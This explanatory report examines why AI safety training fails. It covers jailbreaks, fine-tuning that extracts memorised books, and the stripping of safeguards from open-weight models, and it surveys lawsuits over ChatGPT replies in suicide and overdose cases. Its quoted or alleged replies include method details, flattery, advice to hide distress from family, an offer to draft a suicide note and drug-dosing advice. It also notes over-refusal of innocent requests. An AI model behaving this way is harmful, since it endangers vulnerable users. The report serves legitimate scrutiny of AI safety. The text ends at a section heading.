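# Copyrighted text, drug and weapon instructions, and encouragement of suicide from commercial AI models: what the cases show about the limits of safety training

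## How models are trained to refuse, and what critics conclude when they do not

Companies that sell AI chatbots train the underlying models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon or for the full text of a novel still in copyright. Developers call this safety training, and it does not always work. Researchers have got commercial models to reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books, and plaintiffs in American courts allege that OpenAI's ChatGPT gave advice on drugs and attacks and encouraged people to kill themselves. Some critics treat these cases as faults in a product. Others conclude that safety training only hides what a model can do, and a few argue that no amount of it will make a model safe.

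### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts that text well. Most of the collection comes from the internet. Developers try to filter out harmful material, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report*, a review for governments, that they can hardly be sure of catching all of it in a collection that large. Some passages also end up in the parameters in a form that the model can later reproduce word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

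Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on examples of good replies. The examples that teach refusal pair harmful queries with refusals, as *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes. Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's replies and the developer adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

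Other models can do much of this work. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by OpenAI's own researchers Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), describes how the company did this for o1 and o3. OpenAI wrote a policy for each category of sensitive request and had a model draft answers with the policy in view. A second model removed the unsafe drafts, and OpenAI trained on the rest without the policy in the prompt. In a further round of training, OpenAI rewarded the model according to whether it had refused correctly.

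In this process, the model picks up cues in the wording of requests, and no one writes a rule that the finished model must obey. Xue and colleagues call these cues refusal triggers. They show that harmless phrases in the training examples can become triggers too, so the model also refuses innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. A developer that only trains for more refusals will probably also get more of these mistakes.

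A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of a model and can block it. In experiments reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty reply with a code for recitation and the title of a book. A program outside the model had stopped the text, so the empty reply was not a refusal written by the model. A ban comes later, when the company closes the account of a user who breaks its rules. Filters and bans don't change the model's parameters, and they work only if the company runs the model on its own computers. Developers combine all these safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

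### Five routes to harmful output

The same harmful reply can come from a model with no relevant safeguard or from one whose safeguards someone worked to remove, so it matters how the reply was produced.

The simplest route is plain compliance, where a user asks and the model answers without refusing. Yuan and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's own o3. They asked it for the same technical information about pyrotechnics in two wordings. It fully answered the neutral wording but refused the slightly more sinister one. In their view, refusal training had made the model's behaviour depend on the user's apparent intent and too little on the danger of the answer. A case like this shows that a safeguard was missing or badly aimed, rather than defeated.

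Refusals can also weaken over a long conversation. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes an August 2025 blog post in which OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as an exchange grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This can happen even if the user is not trying to get around them, and a test made up of single questions would miss it.

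In a jailbreak, a user deliberately words a request so that the model gives what its developer trained it to refuse. One research group has extracted copyrighted books from commercial models this way. For models released up to the middle of 2025, Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). They are not really independent, since an attacker learns from each failure, but the calculation shows how a safeguard can stop most attempts and still be weak against a person who keeps trying. A successful jailbreak provides little evidence of how a model responds to people who ask plainly.

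Several companies also sell fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and two others on a writing task, and the altered models then reproduced long passages from copyrighted books that were not among the examples. Because fine-tuning changes the model, the result does not measure how the product behaves for ordinary users. But the models could not have learned hundreds of words of exact text from examples that did not contain them, so fine-tuning is unusually informative about what a model holds.

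Anyone can download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and run it without a filter or an account that a company could close. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues. The next edition of their review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stresses that developers cannot recall a model once they release it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found no mention of training against such tampering in the documentation of any model it analysed. Evidence from altered open-weight models applies poorly to chatbots that a company hosts and monitors.

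The boundaries are blurry. The neutral wording that o3 answered would count as a jailbreak if a user had chosen it after a refusal.

### Three claims of different strength

Critics draw three conclusions from such cases, and the weaker ones can be true while the stronger are false:

1. Refusals sometimes fail.
2. Safety training suppresses knowledge and behaviour without removing them.
3. Safety training therefore cannot make models safe.

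The lawsuits over chatbot replies need little more than claim 1. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Four private plaintiffs who allege that OpenAI's products harmed them also sued that day. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety without grounds, and they add that some guardrails are easy to get around. California sued in November, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns AI agents that escaped from a test. Under consumer-protection law, a state that can show a false promise of safety does not need to explain what goes on inside the model.

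Campaign groups make similar arguments. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the group's head as concluding that "there are no guardrails". Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, found in October 2026 that some protections in the teenage version of ChatGPT did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until they did.

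Florida's attorney general also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with its users and keep them talking. If he is right, some of the harmful behaviour came from the company's own post-training, rather than from pretraining behaviour that safety training failed to cover.

Claim 2 comes from researchers. Liu and colleagues write of books, "Alignment hides memorization rather than removing it." An earlier paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023), provides the theoretical basis. It proves, within a mathematical framework, that if a model has any probability of showing a behaviour, however small, then some prompt will bring the behaviour out, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Training therefore has to remove a behaviour entirely, not just make it rare, to protect the model from an attacker.

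Claim 3 goes only a little further, but the critics who make it add arguments of their own. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) deals with agents, AI systems that act on a user's behalf. It argues that whether it is safe to delete a file depends on who asked and whether they had the authority. If the input contains neither fact, training on inputs and outputs can teach a model only surface features that correlate with safety. The paper calls such methods "structurally incapable". In *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, Baum (2026) argues that alignment training selects for conditional compliance and cannot instil norms.

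Other researchers make a much weaker claim. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three ways of training refusals on three small open-weight models. No method produced robust, easily corrected refusals with little loss of general ability. The researchers warn against treating current methods as a reliable defence, but this does not rule out better ones.

### How the companies answer

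OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in earlier suits of this kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns*, and says it has improved ChatGPT's training on signs of distress. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri responded to the eight states by citing parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections, and offered to work with states on industry-wide rules, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that all of the states' allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI released its version for teenagers. That timing may help the company, but the states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous.

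On claim 1, OpenAI acknowledges that refusals fail but says failures are rare and becoming rarer. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) contrasts the uncommon dangerous conversation with hundreds of millions of safe ones every day. It describes new training to connect warning signs spread over a long conversation, and short notes that carry those signs into later conversations. On deliberately hard internal tests of long conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These figures are relative gains, not success rates, so a 50% gain could mean a rise from 40 safe replies in a hundred to 60, or from 60 to 90.

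The response to Claim 2 differs between books and dangerous knowledge. Liu and colleagues recount that OpenAI told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and that Google told the office much the same. Developers have less reason to deny that their models hold dangerous knowledge. Refusal training was meant to control what models output, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as ordinary practice to train models to resist misuse even when they possess such knowledge.

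The companies respond to claim 3 with better training and more layers of protection. Yuan and colleagues agree that refusal training is brittle, and they propose grading the model's answer instead of the user's request. Each answer gets a score *s* for safety and a score *h* for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product, *h* × *s*. A plainly dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, while a refusal that offers useful alternatives can get a high one. OpenAI used this method in GPT-5 and reports that the remaining failures are less severe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also put stronger safeguards around new models in 2025, including real-time monitoring, because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help with biological weapons. If these safeguards work, the models' refusals do not have to prevent all harm by themselves.

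### What each kind of evidence can settle

The complaints are detailed, but no court has tested them yet. Florida's attorney general claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and pleads everything else "upon information and belief". If the chat logs quoted in a complaint are genuine, they establish what the model wrote and often how the conversation led there, but not whether the reply caused a death or how many similar conversations ended well. Criminal investigators may recover fuller records, but only for the few users who come to police attention.

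Covert tests, in which researchers pose as ordinary users, can show that a particular version of a chatbot gave harmful answers to particular questions. The failure rates depend on the questions the testers chose, and the company may have changed the model before the results were published.

The useful evidence for claim 2 is experimental. A researcher who alters a model and recovers text or behaviour that it had stopped producing can show that something survived safety training, provided that the alteration did not introduce it. Court rulings on copying settle what the law requires of a company, based on the evidence the parties presented, so a judge's finding that a model does or does not store books cannot replace a measurement. Measuring how often harmful output reaches real people requires usage data and incident records, and the companies hold much of that data themselves.

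One kind of safety training that worked reliably would refute claim 3, but no number of failures would prove it, because the next attempt might succeed. Only a theoretical argument could establish that safety training cannot work, and such an argument is only as good as its assumptions. Wolf's proof, for example, shows that a triggering prompt exists, but not that anyone will find it or that a filter would let it through.

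## Lawsuits over suicides after conversations with chatbots

The lawsuits over suicides are the closest thing to a public record of how a chatbot behaves when one person talks to it for months. The plaintiffs quote chat logs at length, and in the best-documented case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, both sides have presented their interpretations of the same conversations in court. They disagree about whether OpenAI left out safeguards, the safeguards weakened over time, or the user bypassed them.

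Anyone thinking about suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, and many other countries have their own crisis lines.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had been using the company's app, Character.AI, on which people talk to invented companions. Her lawyers call it the first wrongful-death suit against an AI company in the United States.

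Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports Garcia's allegations that the company designed and marketed predatory chatbots to minors, and that these encouraged inappropriate conversations and led to her son's death. Her complaint is mainly about harm from chatbots that worked as their makers intended, rather than a failure to refuse. None of the five routes to harmful output quite fits this account, though plain compliance is the closest.

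In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) covers the part of the ruling that drew most attention from lawyers, the judge's treatment of the chatbot as a product. Futurism explains that product liability law doesn't apply to services, so a company that can call its chatbot a service avoids some of the strictest rules. But the judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which meant taking the allegations as true, and did not test any evidence about the chatbot. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the case ended without a verdict.

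### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025, a little over four months after their son Adam died at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the fullest version of the family's case, he began writing about anxiety and emptiness that autumn. In December he told ChatGPT that he found the possibility of suicide calming, and from January the conversations turned to methods.

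ChatGPT's alleged replies were inconsistent. It often gave the information he asked for, sometimes with crisis resources attached. When he wrote that he meant to die that night, it gently suggested that he reach out for help and continued the conversation. In March, it once responded to a question about a method with crisis resources instead of an answer, but it answered after he gave a harmless reason for asking. His parents' lawyers allege that ChatGPT had suggested such a reason shortly before. Some replies resembled what a counsellor might write. One said that the part of him that hesitated was worth listening to, and another, after one attempt, warned him that he was in danger and suggested medical attention.

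Other alleged replies contain no dangerous information. After Adam described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly told him it was wise not to open up to her about his pain for the time being. It allegedly also urged him not to let his family find signs of his plan and, in his last days, offered to help him write a suicide note.

The family's lawyers also allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content, flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, yet OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation.

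The comparison of mentions is limited evidence, because ChatGPT tends to write longer messages than its users and its mentions may include replies that recommend a suicide hotline. The flags are better evidence because they help show what OpenAI could have known at the time. Even if the company had acted only on scores above 90%, it would have had 23 occasions to do so. The software also missed the last photograph Adam sent, giving it a score of 0%, though his parents' lawyers treat it as the clearest warning of all.

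### Three explanations for the same replies

The family argues that the model simply complied with Adam's requests, and that OpenAI chose to let it. OpenAI's July 2022 behaviour guidelines called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when a user requested self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, which instructed the assistant to give distressed users space to feel heard, to provide crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". A February 2025 revision left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and placed it under a heading about taking extra care. Edelson PC says that with these changes OpenAI removed a bright-line rule for the sake of engagement.

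The guidelines support only part of that. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm", which doesn't necessarily cover a teenager's account of his own distress. The later guidance, as TIME also notes, still forbade the model to encourage self-harm. So the new guidelines may explain why ChatGPT kept talking, but they don't easily explain why it gave technical answers. Those answers look more like a failure of training to produce the behaviour OpenAI had specified.

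OpenAI's explanation is that its safeguards weaken in long exchanges, which it acknowledged in a blog post on the day the family sued. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the post also set out planned improvements, including better blocking of content and easier access to emergency services.

In test results that OpenAI published the same month, and that Edelson PC cites, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions that sought instructions for self-harm but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. A company that looked only at the first score would have had no reason to worry. The two tests may also have differed in difficulty, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

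Long conversations would produce more failures even if no safeguard weakened. Suppose a model answers risky messages badly at a constant rate of one in a hundred. Over 100 such messages, it would give at least one bad answer in about 63% of conversations (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63). OpenAI's statement implies that the failure rate per message also rises. Testing this would require comparing the rates early and late in many conversations, because one user's chat logs are not enough. The distinction matters because a limit on conversation length would help in both cases, while training on long conversations is aimed mainly at a rising rate.

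The Raines' lawyers reject the explanation as a distraction and allege that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange. If they are right, a test of single questions should have caught some of these failures. Perhaps the test questions were easier to recognise as dangerous than the ones he asked.

In court, OpenAI has put more weight on what Adam did. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company's answer to the suit, filed on 25 November 2025, blames misuse of the product. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports its argument that he got around the safety features and so broke the terms of use. That would make the case a jailbreak. One exchange in the complaint, in which he gave a harmless reason for asking, loosely fits that description. But if ChatGPT had already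 suggested that reason, getting past the refusal did not take much skill or intent. He also would not have needed to evade a safeguard for ChatGPT to tell him not to confide in his mother.

In the logs that the family has made public, the chatbot gave some answers without resistance and at least one after first refusing. The weakening that OpenAI describes may have contributed, but the excerpts are too few to show a trend.

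### What OpenAI says about the cause of Adam's death

OpenAI also denies that its product caused the death. In its filing, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), it argues that a "full reading of his chat history" supports this. The company says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he described having had recurring suicidal thoughts several years before he first used it. According to passages of the filing quoted in Claims Journal (2025), he also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him and been ignored.

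The number of referrals was small relative to the volume of conversation, which the family's lawyers put at more than 650 messages on the busiest days. If about 100 referrals each answered a different flagged message, roughly a quarter of the 377 flagged messages drew one. This estimate is crude because nobody outside the case can match referrals to messages. It also leaves out what followed each referral, and a hotline number does less good if the next paragraph resumes the discussion of methods.

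His earlier suicidal thoughts are a more serious difficulty for the plaintiffs, whose own complaint quotes him as saying that they began when he was about 11. This history makes it harder to establish what would have happened without ChatGPT. But it doesn't clear the company, because suicide safeguards exist mainly for people who are already at risk, and a chatbot's reply can increase that risk.

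OpenAI also invokes Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. This defense raises the legal question of whether text written by a company's own model counts as other people's content. The answer would not show whether the safeguards worked.

### The suits of November 2025 and the coordinated cases

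Seven more people or families sued OpenAI in California on 6 November 2025. Four of the suits concern people who died by suicide: Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joe Ceccanti. In the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin sued over psychological harm to themselves.

Shamblin was 23. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), his parents allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused his mental illness and death by isolating him, making him dependent on it and encouraging him. A petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) makes similar claims for all seven suits and Raine together. It cites human-like mannerisms, flattery, a memory that stored intimate details, and a design that keeps users talking at any hour. It also alleges that ChatGPT often fails to recognise acute distress. This account doesn't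 involve a jailbreak. If the allegations are true, the users mostly talked to ChatGPT in the way its design encouraged, and the weakening of safeguards over long conversations is the most relevant of the five routes.

The court granted the petition on 3 February 2026 and brought together 12 cases. OpenAI supported the move, while the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases and barred motions over the exchange of evidence until a trial judge was assigned. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date appears to have been set. OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, which again raises the question from Garcia.

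Federal courts have also begun to rule, so far on procedure. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a murder and suicide, although a similar suit was under way in state court. Courthouse News reports that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. He did not have to decide whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths.

### The suits of 2026

On 11 June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide. Reports describe the alleged fault differently. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a claim that the chatbot's design led to the death, while Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, describes a claim that ChatGPT did not do enough to prevent it. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* groups the case with suits accusing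 the chatbot of encouraging or aiding self-harm. A chatbot can respond poorly to someone who confides in it without encouraging self-harm. Failing to help is a lesser fault than encouragement, and it calls for better recognition of distress, since there may have been no request for the model to refuse.

Around the start of July, a Californian man with bipolar disorder also sued, alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. He survived, so unlike the user in a wrongful-death case, he can testify about how he understood the replies.

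Three of the suits filed on 14 October come from Mariah Hill, Garrett Works and the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents all three, alleges that Hill and Works suffered psychosis after months of manipulation by ChatGPT. Both are recovering. It also alleges that the chatbot, unprompted, drew Mathias into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering. In late March he began to write about suicide and asked ChatGPT whether he should end his life. According to The San Francisco Focal, the family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticised death. In their announcement, the family's lawyers do not mention whether ChatGPT also pointed him to a crisis line.

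These conversations took place about seven months after OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken. If the allegations are true, the changes it had made by then were not enough to protect this user. But some of the supporting evidence is weak. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that his father counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions, but any long discussion of ancient ethics would contain them. His lawyers also say that the police found no family or emotional cause for the user's death, which is only weak evidence that the chatbot caused it.

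### Failure to refuse and emotional dependence

The complaints mix two faults that need different remedies. One is a failure to refuse, in which the model gives information or help that its developer meant it to withhold. Some suits are mainly about this failure, such as the one over Sam Nelson's fatal overdose. The other is that the model flatters users, agrees with their bleakest thoughts, and becomes a substitute for the people around them.

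A developer could stop a chatbot from giving information about suicide methods without changing how it treats a vulnerable user. A version of ChatGPT that never discussed methods might still have told Adam Raine not to open up to his mother. In the Habib case, hardly any of the alleged replies contain information that a refusal would have withheld. Making a chatbot colder and less flattering would not necessarily stop it from answering dangerous questions either.

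Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Post-training can produce it, because a model rewarded for replies that people rate highly will learn to please them. The Raines' lawyers quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". The admission shows that OpenAI's methods could produce a sycophantic model and that its tests before release could miss the problem. But OpenAI was describing an update from late April 2025, after Adam had died, so the quotation does not establish how the version he used behaved.

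If the flattery came from post-training, only ChatGPT's technical answers about methods are relevant to the claim that safety training hides what a model learned earlier. A different refusal rule might not have stopped the flattery either. In September 2025 a group of clinicians urged OpenAI to have ChatGPT respond to any suicidal message by saying that it is not human and directing the person to someone they trust or to a crisis line. Their proposal addresses both faults because ChatGPT would withhold help with self-harm and decline to act as a confidant.

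### The states' charge of false promises

The eight attorneys general who sued in October 2026 represent Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI promised safety without grounds, a claim that does not require them to separate these causes. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states focus particularly on what OpenAI told parents, including ratings that presented its app as suitable from the age of 12 or 13. The examples of harm in the suits include replies that promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it, as well as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of delusions. The states also allege that OpenAI rushed out new models with too little testing.

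Florida's suit of June 2026 rests on similar concerns, so nine state courts may consider many of the same claims in parallel. In all nine, the main issue is whether what OpenAI told the public matched what it knew. A drop from a perfect score on single questions to 73.5% in longer conversations could matter more in these cases than any one family's chat logs. A state could win on such evidence without proving that ChatGPT caused any deaths.

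### How far complaints can be trusted as evidence

Lawyers write complaints to win, so they choose quotations that help their case. The Raine complaint quotes the harmful replies at length but describes the clearest instance of resistance only in a bracketed note that ChatGPT "[i]nitially resists", so a reader cannot judge how firm that refusal was. OpenAI says that the family's excerpts "require more context" but has filed the additional material under seal, so outsiders cannot check its selection either.

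The 33 suits have overlapping lawyers, so they should also not be counted as 33 separate discoveries of the same fault. The list of design faults in the petition of November 2025 matches one in the Raine complaint almost word for word, and the eight states share counsel and use long identical passages in their filings. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* describes the coordinated cases as arising from one product, GPT-4o. The suits may well reflect a common fault, but a common template would produce some of the same resemblance.

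A harder problem is the lack of a comparison group. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and in a population that large some people will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes. Altman estimated in September 2025 that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died. His guess does not distinguish people the chatbot harmed from those it failed to help or did not affect. The lawsuits also leave out people it helped. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare people at similar risk who used different versions of the model or did not use it at all.

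The timing of events in a single case is weak evidence of cause. The Raines' lawyers point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the guidelines changed in February. But his condition was also getting worse in those months. Growing distress could have led him to use ChatGPT more, heavier use could have deepened his distress, and both could easily have happened at once.

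Courts can decide these cases without scientific proof that a chatbot caused a suicide. California juries generally consider whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which can be true even if there were other causes. Plaintiffs may also have to prove what the company knew. TIME reports that the Raines' lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them.

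Full logs would help with several of the disputes above by letting an expert count how often ChatGPT pointed Adam to help, read what it wrote next, and check whether its refusals became rarer as conversations grew longer. With records of the model version and its memory contents, OpenAI or an expert with access could rerun the conversations many times to see whether the harmful replies were typical or rare. Internal test results and staff messages could show what the company knew before it launched GPT-4o, allegedly after compressing months of planned safety testing into a week. At a trial, each side could also cross-examine the other's experts on causation. If the cases settle as Garcia did, the public may never see most of this material.

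## Drug doses and attack plans in lawsuits and criminal investigations

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student from California, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and his stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 12 May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drug use with him and began advising him after OpenAI changed the model. Their suit is mainly about information that ChatGPT had once withheld, whereas many of the suicide suits are about how a chatbot treated someone in despair.

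### When ChatGPT stopped refusing Sam Nelson

The earliest known refusal dates from 19 November 2023, according to SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), which draws on chat logs that Nelson's mother gave the site. Nelson, then 18, asked how much of a widely sold herbal drug he could take, saying he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT declined and told him to see a health professional. He replied that in that case he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the page.

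His parents' complaint covers events from January 2024. According to PPC Land (2026), it reproduces a refusal from ChatGPT dated 9 April 2024. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May. In June, ChatGPT's memory feature recorded that he had a drug problem. By 1 December, the chatbot was listing the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another, and by May 2025 it was tailoring its advice to his weight and tolerance.

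These dates fit a change of model only loosely. The launch came about five weeks after the April refusal, but the earliest dated advice in PPC Land's account came more than six months after the launch. OpenAI also released new behaviour guidelines, the Model Spec, around that time. The parents allege that OpenAI used them to instruct the model to inform users about drugs without trying to change their minds or sounding preachy. The memory feature was also new that year.

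The parents also argue that such detailed advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Both allegations can be true, because an instruction not to preach might explain why ChatGPT stopped lecturing him but doesn't obviously permit advice on doses.

### Why a change of model matters

If the parents are right, the refusals disappeared because OpenAI replaced the model that produced them, without anyone having to defeat a safeguard, and a user would have had no way of knowing. A developer has to train refusals into each new model and check that they still work, for instance by asking the old and new versions the same questions. The allegation supports the claim that refusals sometimes fail, but it is weaker evidence that safety training cannot work, because the older model did refuse.

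However, SFGATE found in the logs that Nelson often reworded his questions or told ChatGPT not to dodge them. In February 2025 the chatbot warned him that a drug combination was unsafe, then gave specific advice after he softened the question. That was a jailbreak of a sort, though it took very little effort. The older model might have been as easy to get around, but nobody knows, because Nelson left the November 2023 exchange after one refusal.

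A conversation on 17 May 2025 looks more like the weakening of safeguards over long exchanges that OpenAI has acknowledged. Someone using Nelson's account described a possible overdose, and ChatGPT called it a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours it still gave some warnings but also advised him on how to strengthen a drug's effects. When he asked it to leave out the medical dangers because he did not want to worry, it largely reassured him.

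His parents offer another explanation for such lapses. They allege that OpenAI gave GPT-4o a compressed context window, so the model considered only a limited amount of recent text when it replied. It would then have lost access to earlier warnings. Memory could have made the problem worse by carrying his interest in drugs into new conversations. Both mechanisms could operate without any change to what the model had learned in safety training.

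Rerunning his questions on both models, with and without his history, could distinguish between these explanations. But outsiders would probably need OpenAI's help to run this test, because the company retired GPT-4o in February 2026, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*.

In response to the suit, OpenAI said the conversations "took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available". It added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that it has continued to strengthen the chatbot's responses in sensitive situations. In its statement, OpenAI did not dispute the quoted replies. The statement offers limited reassurance, since the parents allege that one replacement model was worse than its predecessor. Test results would be more useful. SFGATE reports that on OpenAI's own grading of health conversations, the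 version Nelson used scored 32% on realistic cases and 0% on hard ones, while a more advanced later model still scored below 70% on the realistic cases. These scores cover health advice in general, so they don't show how often either model would have refused his questions.

### What ChatGPT told him on the last night

The parents' lawyers have overstated part of their case. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, one of them says that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous combination "without offering even the most basic warning" that it could be fatal. But according to PPC Land, the complaint itself notes that ChatGPT had written earlier in the same conversation that mixing such drugs is "how people stop breathing". The lawyers also call the recommended dose unprompted. Nelson does not seem to have asked for an amount, but he had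 brought up the second drug himself.

ChatGPT told him to take that drug only if he had not been drinking, but then suggested an amount anyway. The toxicology report found alcohol in his blood, so OpenAI could argue that he ignored the warning. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would never have recommended any dose in that situation, and that AI does not ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires. An obvious question would have been whether he had been drinking.

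The parents want the court to order OpenAI to use fixed refusals for questions about illegal drugs, end conversations automatically during a medical crisis, and pause ChatGPT Health, a newer product. Advocates of harm reduction, who try to make drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop first, would probably object to the fixed refusals. Nelson's first recorded question was an attempt to avoid an overdose, and the refusal gave him no safety information. There seems to be no good evidence on whether people who are refused give up or turn to a worse source. A chatbot could also explain the danger and direct people to urgent help without suggesting a dose.

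Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) also reports an allegation that ChatGPT told Nelson how to obtain illegal drugs. None of the published excerpts shows it explaining how to make such drugs.

### The Las Vegas explosion

Police usually make attack cases public, and they have less reason than a plaintiff's lawyer to blame the chatbot. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck that then exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said the following week that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack and had asked it about explosives, firearms and the law on fireworks. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device.

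OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal acts. The questions police described were about materials and rules, and police did not publish a design written by the chatbot. The sheriff's remark is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT helped Livelsberger build a weapon. He also had military training, which makes it harder to attribute much of his knowledge to ChatGPT. Neither the police nor OpenAI said that the company had flagged his account before the explosion.

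### The Florida State University shooting

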